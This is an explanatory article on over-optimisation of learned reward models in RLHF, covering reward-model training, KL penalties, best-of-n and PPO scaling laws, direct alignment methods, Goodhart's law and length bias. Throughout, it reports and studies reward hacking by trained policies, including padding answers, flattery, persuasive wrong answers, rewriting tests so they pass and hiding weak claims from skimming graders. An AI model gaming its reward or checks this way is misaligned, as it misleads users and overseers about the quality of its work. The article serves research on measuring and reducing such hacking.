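# Over-optimisation of learned reward models in RLHF, and whether segment-level rewards reduce reward hacking

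## What is a learned reward model, and what does it mean to over-optimise it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as making a summary good or a reply tactful. People compare answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat models.

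The reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly. Some training against its score usually improves the answers, but too much can make them worse even as the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation.

### From human comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes the standard recipe from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of internet text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on some 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that answers what people ask. In reinforcement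 learning, "policy" means the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model later serves as the reference policy, and researchers measure how far the policy drifts from it.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A single ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

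To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer (the part that turns internal activity into next-token probabilities) and made the network output a single number instead. Write that number as r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training has to tie it to the contractors' choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

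P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If y₁ scores one point higher, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. For each pair in the data, with y_c the answer that the person chose and y_r the one that the person rejected, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

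For the same one-point gap, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. After training on all the pairs, the network gives higher scores to the kinds of answer that people picked.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change it, so a score has no natural zero and means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Xiao and Zhu (2025) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the reward model is trained to rank pairs of answers but then scores each answer independently. The next stage of training uses these individual scores.

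Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human preferences by splitting their contractors into five groups, training on the choices of four and testing on those of the fifth. The reward models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups that supplied the training data. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. It was still wrong on more than a quarter of the comparisons. Most of the answers compared came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so the test gives less assurance about the other kinds of answers that reinforcement learning goes on to produce.

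### Training against the score

The last stage needs prompts but no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference policy. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the log-ratio is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so with β at 0.1 the second term subtracts about 0.3 from the answer's score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log-ratio equals the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. The second term is therefore called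 the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it move further away. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

Most algorithms for this stage are policy-gradient methods. They sample answers from the policy, then adjust its parameters to make well-rewarded answers more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. An answer must count as well rewarded only if it scores better than expected. Otherwise, a policy whose answers all score between 5 and 6 would be pushed to make all of them more probable. The advantage measures this as the reward that followed a choice minus the reward expected before it.

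Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates an advantage for every token using another network, the value model, which predicts at each point in an answer how much reward is still to come. If the prediction is 0.5 before a token and 0.2 after it, and no reward arrives in between, the token's advantage is −0.3. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the desired direction, relative to the policy that generated the current batch of answers, PPO stops pushing it further. The KL penalty instead penalises distance from the reference policy, which can still grow large over many small updates. Some later algorithms don't use a value model. One that Lambert describes compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

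A much simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no gradients or further training, but the model must generate n answers to every prompt. A larger n means a harder search for high scores. This makes the method convenient for studying over-optimisation, because experimenters can control the optimisation pressure by changing n.

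### When the score and the quality part company

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximises. It stands in for the quality that people want, which nobody can observe directly at scale. To find out whether quality has risen or fallen, an experimenter needs a second measure to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. This can come from human ratings, but it often comes from a larger reward model because such a model can score millions of answers cheaply, though it too is a stand-in for people.

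Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Lambert writes that the training score typically rises throughout, while quality on other evaluations rises at first and then declines. The same can happen with best-of-n sampling as n grows.

He distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may still get high scores from the reward model on new prompts, because it has become better at earning the score in general. The fault lies in what the score measures. Testing on held-out prompts, the standard guard against overfitting, therefore does not reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the responses.

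Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without the quality that the reward was meant to track. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the gap between the proxy and the true objective, and lists needless length and flattery among its common forms. Many writers use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" interchangeably, but it helps to reserve "over-optimisation" for the part of a reward curve where the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. A policy can pad its answers to raise its proxy reward while also becoming more accurate. If the gain in accuracy outweighs the padding, the gold reward still rises, so the policy is hacking the reward without over-optimising it, at least so far. An experimenter who watches only the average gold reward will miss the hacking.

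A reward can also come from a short program instead of a learned model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or code with a set of tests, the program can return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is called a verifiable reward, and developers now rely on it heavily for training in mathematics and coding. Unlike a learned model, a checking program applies its rule in the same way to strange text as to ordinary text, but policies can still hack the reward because of what the rule leaves out. If the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning passes. If the policy can edit files, it may rewrite the tests, which is another form of hacking that Wang and colleagues list.

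A learned reward model's score is a statistical estimate from past comparisons rather than the output of an explicit rule, so it can be wrong in ways that no one chose and no one can detect by reading the parameters. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because an accident of reward-model training gave those tokens a high score. A programmer can fix an explicit rule by rewriting it, but fixing a learned model requires retraining it on new judgements or a different kind of judgement, and the retrained model will have errors of its own.

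### One answer at four grains

So far the reward has been a single number for a complete answer, given at its end: a whole-answer reward. A reward model can also score smaller units. Suppose a user asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and who stepped out first, and the policy replies: "Great question! Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Buzz Aldrin stepped out first." The date is right. The name is wrong, since Neil Armstrong was first. With invented scores, four reward models might treat the reply like this:

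| Unit of scoring | Scores |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | +0.3 |
| Sentence | "Great question!" +0.2; "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969." +1.0; "Buzz Aldrin stepped out first." −0.9 |
| Phrase | "Great question!" +0.2; "Apollo 11 landed" +0.2; "on 20 July 1969." +0.8; "Buzz Aldrin" −1.0; "stepped out first." +0.1 |
| Token (the name only) | "Buzz" −0.3; "Ald" −0.6; "rin" −0.1 |

The scores add up from row to row only to keep the example simple; four separately trained models would not agree so neatly.

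The score for the whole answer is middling and doesn't show why. The algorithm needs many samples to work out that the name lowered the score, a problem that reinforcement learning calls credit assignment. Scoring each sentence narrows the fault to the last sentence, and scoring each phrase narrows it to two words. Both are segment-level rewards. In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, the natural segment is a step of the argument, and a model that scores steps is called a process reward model. Token-level rewards divide the answer further, but the benefit is doubtful because a fragment such as "rin" is hard to score on its own. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, includes fragments such as "cod" and "redd", and a fragment's contribution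 depends on the tokens that come after it. They prefer to score short stretches of text that are complete in meaning.

Scoring parts of an answer also requires an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one value, and the choice of rule matters a good deal. The five phrase scores above sum to 0.3, average 0.06, and have a minimum of −1.0. Taking the minimum gives the reply the score of its worst phrase, whereas under the sum, a second "Great question!" would raise the reply's score by another 0.2.

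A reward model that scores parts of an answer need not be trained on labels for those parts. People can label the parts individually, but Yin and colleagues train their segment-level model on preferences between whole answers, and the model learns during training how to divide the credit among segments. Lambert describes a related case, the outcome reward model, which outputs a score at every token even though all the tokens in an answer share one training label, which records whether the final result was correct.

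Yin and colleagues argue for segment-level rewards largely on the grounds that they help the policy learn. A single reward at the end of a long text is a sparse signal, which makes updates noisy and training inefficient, and denser rewards reduce both problems. But a policy that learns faster from a flawed score may also exploit its flaws sooner. Segment scores could make a reward model harder to exploit, since a false sentence would no longer be hidden by the quality of the rest of the answer. They could also make it easier to exploit, since each score is another estimate that can be wrong, and a policy can collect many of them in one answer. Which of these happens in practice, and under what conditions, is an empirical question.

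## How does true quality change as the reward model's score rises?

When a reward model gives a single score to a whole answer, true quality usually rises and then falls as that score increases. Fairly simple formulas fit this pattern, but most of the measurements behind them use another reward model in place of people to judge quality. The pattern is the baseline for judging whether scoring parts of an answer changes over-optimisation.

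*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early study that used human judgements to measure this change in quality. The team trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, optimising several policies against the same reward model to different degrees. Labellers then compared the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with those preferences. The team also used best-of-n to optimise against ROUGE, an automatic metric based on overlap with a reference text, and found that quality peaked sooner and considerably lower than with the learned reward.

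Each point on a curve like this requires many human comparisons. Fitting a formula takes many points, and neighbouring points differ only slightly.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a reward model in their place. Their paper is the founding measurement of over-optimisation, and later work mostly copies its design. The gold reward was the score from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train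 proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is larger than the proxies in order to simulate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture.

Gao and colleagues then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO in others, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward so one unit was one standard deviation. Nearly all PPO runs had no KL penalty. In the few that had one, the penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping early would have.

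One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top-scoring one was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it was a description of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward fluctuates like this on any single prompt, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

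### The two laws and their peaks

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues write that square root as d. They found that the gold reward R follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

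The logarithm is natural. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to each method's data separately, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly that gain declines.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d. Setting each to zero gives the position of the peak, shown here with invented coefficients:

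| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.25 | α = 1, β = 0.5 |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) = 2 | e^(α/β − 1) = 2.72 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats (n about 147) | 7.4 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) = 1 | β · e^(α/β − 1) = 1.36 |

Gao and colleagues converted n into KL with a standard formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 4 nats for 147. In the best-of-n example, the gold reward reaches 0.83 with 10 samples, and the next 137 add only 0.17. By 60,000 samples, the gold reward has fallen to 0.66. In the reinforcement-learning example, it is 1.0 at 1 nat, rises to 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and falls to 0.98 at 25.

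The reinforcement-learning peak is also very sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. A developer whose estimate of β is slightly wrong could stop training much too early or much too late.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new results well. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker. It also extrapolated to larger distances than those used for the fit, but they had not fixed its form before collecting those data. It also can't hold at the very start of training, since it implies an infinite slope at d = 0, but the forms they tried without this defect fitted or extrapolated worse. No formula they tried fitted the proxy reward satisfactorily.

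*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula for the KL of best-of-n gives an upper bound, not the exact value. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, choosing the better one can never produce a KL above log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its n samples. That is a fair assumption for long answers but less so for short ones such as "A sponge", and repeats become more likely as n grows. On prompts with short answers, the points with the largest n on a best-of-n curve therefore probably have a smaller KL than the plots suggest.

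A flawed reward model does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so no amount of best-of-n sampling makes the result worse. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe conditions under which quality improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

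### Reward model size, data and policy size

With the policy and data held fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for all the proxies, and only β fell as the proxies grew. This suggests that a larger reward model mainly postpones the decline in gold reward and so raises the peak. Because the coefficients change smoothly, a developer can estimate the peak for one size of reward model from results with other sizes.

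More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training for longer on the same comparisons didn't make up for the shortage. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies generally improved faster above the threshold, but they did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup.

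"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" hypothesises that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or the amount of training data, but it offers only weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis holds, developers could use held-out loss to learn something about a reward model's robustness before training any policy against it.

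Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. They tested only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

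### Why KL cannot compare optimisation methods

KL divergence works well for comparing how hard policies have been optimised with the same method, but not with different methods, because PPO used far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to lower it.

Best-of-n picks among answers sampled from the starting policy, so its KL grows only with about the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the one before, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of the KL may come from changes that have nothing to do with the reward. A policy that switched from American to British spelling would move away from the reference policy, perhaps without changing either its proxy or its gold reward. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A PPO policy at 10 nats may therefore be less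 over-optimised than a best-of-n policy at 10 nats.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n sampling and PPO looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but then reached a higher peak. KL should also be used cautiously when comparing whole-answer and segment-level rewards. Changing the reward changes the direction in which the policy moves, so two policies at equal KL have not necessarily been optimised equally.

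### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three such methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is the best known, and IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions.

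The derivation starts from ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β. The ideal policy for that objective has a known form: take each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

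The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares two answers to the same prompt. The remaining loss involves only the policy and the reference policy. Minimising it trains the policy and, implicitly, a reward model at the same time.

These methods have no separate proxy score, so Rafailov and colleagues varied β, which controls how far the policy may drift. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each method. Their gold measure was the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset. As the KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs that allowed more drift often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The policy had seen no comparison twice by then, so memorising repeated examples can't have caused the decline.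 The pattern also appeared with Gemma 2 on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

Model size affected over-optimisation here, in contrast to Gao and colleagues' result for policies. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it, and with IPO the largest model showed little or no decline. The two results probably do not conflict, because in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, so increasing the size of the policy also increases the size of the reward model.

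The reinforcement-learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports the finding that quality rises and then falls, but it can't show which of the two laws describes that pattern.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to comparisons that constrain the policy too little. Suppose a dataset has two conflicting comparisons for a prompt, in which one person preferred answer A to answer B and another preferred B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The trained policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could give each a tiny probability and nearly all the rest to answer C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a minute fraction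 of the possible answers, so nearly every answer is unjudged, like C.

They checked this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree of possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences, then trained it on one preference between two of them. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences absent from the data, while the probability of the two compared sequences fell. Direct alignment on a fixed dataset does not score the new answers that a policy starts to write, whereas the reward model in ordinary RLHF does, even if inaccurately. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons had no clear relationship with the win rate, so the training statistics gave little warning either.

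### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL that the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ).

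The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain, so adding KL when comparisons are few, or comparisons when KL is small, doesn't help.

The theory behind this treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model the comparisons contain no information about any others. A policy that relies on them therefore can't expect to do better than the best of 2M draws, so its ceiling grows with √(log M). Separately, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the combined ceiling.

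If the formula is right, extra comparisons soon bring small returns. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the data ceiling by only 12%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the log of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many would justify at most about 2.3 more nats.

To test the law, they repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models. The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

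For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits explained around 95% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% given in their abstract, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker.

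The new law mostly fills a gap in Gao and colleagues' account. Their fitted coefficients absorb the effect of the data, whereas the new law makes the useful KL depend on the data explicitly, so no fixed KL budget suits every reward model. The law may also correct their threshold of 2,000 comparisons. A single smooth curve fits the Qwen3 proxies from 600 comparisons upwards, so a sudden start seems unlikely, perhaps because the newer models have learned more before reward training begins. The law does not replace the older curves, because it describes the highest gold reward that a policy can reach, not how fast quality falls when a policy is over-optimised.

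Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning either. As an idealised substitute, they weighted the 8,192 sampled answers towards those with higher proxy rewards. This method can't produce an answer outside the sample, whereas a policy in real training can drift towards answers that the reference model would almost never write.

### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show about people

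The sponge riddle shows a weakness in using a gold model to measure true quality. Gao and colleagues' gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. Most people would surely choose the sponge, but the experiment counts the pothole as the better answer. A policy that learned to give more answers of that kind would get a higher gold reward.

The proxies are trained on the gold model's labels, so they are trained to reproduce its mistakes too. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that pads its answers raises both its proxy score and its gold score. In ordinary RLHF, a policy can exploit differences between the reward model and the labels, and also differences between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues measured only the first kind of failure, and they call the lack of the second their main limitation. Human approval could therefore start to fall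 while a synthetic gold reward is still rising. The gold model also becomes less trustworthy as optimisation proceeds, because it learned mostly from answers written before any reinforcement learning.

The measured effect of over-optimisation can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, compares reward models trained on three sets of labels: from crowdworkers, from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. It optimises against each reward model with PPO, best-of-n and fine-tuning the policy on best-of-n answers. With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose and then fell, as it did with the noisy simulated pool. With GPT-4 as both labeller and judge, the win rate did not decline, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although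 people had preferred PPO.

One GPT-4 prompt matched the majority view of three crowdworkers 68% of the time, slightly more often than another crowdworker did, at 66%. But GPT-4 was more consistent than people, scoring 0.1 on a measure of how much an annotator's judgements vary, compared with 0.35 for people. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that the variation in human labels may make the reward model worse, and so easier to over-optimise. Using a judge chosen for its high agreement with people can therefore still hide the decline that people would see.

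Noisy labels can't be the only cause of over-optimisation, because it still occurred with Gao and colleagues' proxies, even though their gold model labelled every pair with perfect consistency. Most of those proxies were much smaller than AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter models, and they were tested on up to 60,000 samples per prompt instead of 1,024. With GPT-4's consistent labels, quality in AlpacaFarm may also decline, but only beyond the range tested.

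## What do policies exploit, and why does optimisation find it?

Policies exploit whatever raises the reward model's score more easily than real improvement does. In practice, this has included longer answers, agreement with the user, and persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Training favours any high-scoring answer, whether the score reflects the answer's quality or an error in the reward model.

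This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law, which often occur together. Answer length can illustrate all four, because longer answers are often better and reward models often favour them.

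### Noise alone does not turn the curve down

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, such as a bonus for extra words regardless of what they add. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for the bonus. If quality X and error Z are independent and both follow bell curves, the average quality of answers with score s is

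E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

E stands for an average and Var for a variance, which measures spread. The fraction at the end is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so answers that score 2 points above average are only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the same answers are half a point better.

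Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable, since any inexact measure produces it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. In the equal-variance example, a developer would halve every apparent gain. The ranking of the answers would stay the same, so the highest-scoring one would still be the best choice.

The fraction can never be negative, so under these assumptions expected quality always rises with the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward eventually fell, so some other factor must also have affected it.

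The errors may not follow a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm, and long tails make the strong one more likely.

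An invented example shows how rare errors can matter. Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, but a glitch adds 20 points to the score of one answer in 10,000, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is then on average 1.8 points better in quality than a typical answer, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is 2.1 points better. The highest-scoring of 10,000 is only 1.1 points better, because a sample that large usually contains a glitched answer, which is always selected. Average quality falls from its peak even though the glitch is unrelated to quality. It is still above its starting level, and with best-of-n it can't fall below that level unless the errors favour worse answers.

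### Unfamiliar answers, padding and manipulation

A reward model's errors can start to favour worse answers once optimisation moves beyond the kind of text the model was trained on, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Suppose labellers compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. A reward model that learned "longer is better" would usually pick the better answer in that range. It would also score a 1,500-word answer above a shorter one, even if the long answer made the one fact the user wanted hard to find.

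Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes of this failure. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy simplifies the true relationship, for instance by fitting a straight line to the early part of a curve. In the second, a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. For example, if an application cuts off every answer at 500 words, a longer answer may lose its conclusion, and comparisons between shorter answers do not show this.

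*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward. They linked it to β, the coefficient for how quickly the gains decline, and regressional Goodhart to α. Their interpretation fits the finding that β fell as reward models grew, since a larger model plausibly scores unfamiliar answers more accurately. But they reached it partly by elimination and did not test it directly. Rare, large errors on familiar text could also bend the gold reward curve.

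Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, someone who knows a subject well may write an answer that is both better and longer, but a policy that merely adds words does not make its answers better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this form for interventions, whereas selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. This distinction may matter for the choice of optimisation method, because the longer answers that best-of-n selects may still contain more information, whereas reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes and can make answers longer without adding information.

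In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals undermines the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A policy that pads its answers resembles the breeders, but it can learn to pad by trial and error without representing anything about how the scoring works. A clearer adversarial case would be a policy that hides a weak claim deep in a long answer because graders tend to skim. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies. Wang and colleagues expect more capable policies to exploit the evaluator's own biases.

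### Length

Training can easily exploit length because sampled answers always vary in length. If the longer ones score higher, training makes the next batch longer. Better reasoning appears by chance much less often. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that optimisation shifts towards surface features because they are easier to produce than better solutions.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models using PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD contains synthetic dialogue, in which a language model was prompted to write both the better and worse replies. They grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training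 within each band, where a gain can't come from a large increase in length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
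| Pairs whose preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The estimate that 2% of the gain was not explained by length is uncertain, because few answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare within each length band. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%, which is still small. Stack's gain depended less on length, possibly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

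Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. The simulated AlpacaFarm annotators used as judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length-only reward, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive writing. Without the penalty, the length-only policy won only 53% and 51%.

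These policies hacked the reward, at least in part. The experiment does not show over-optimisation, because the simulated annotators still preferred the trained policies to the starting model. But the results cast doubt on how much of the apparent improvement came from anything the reward model had learned about good answers.

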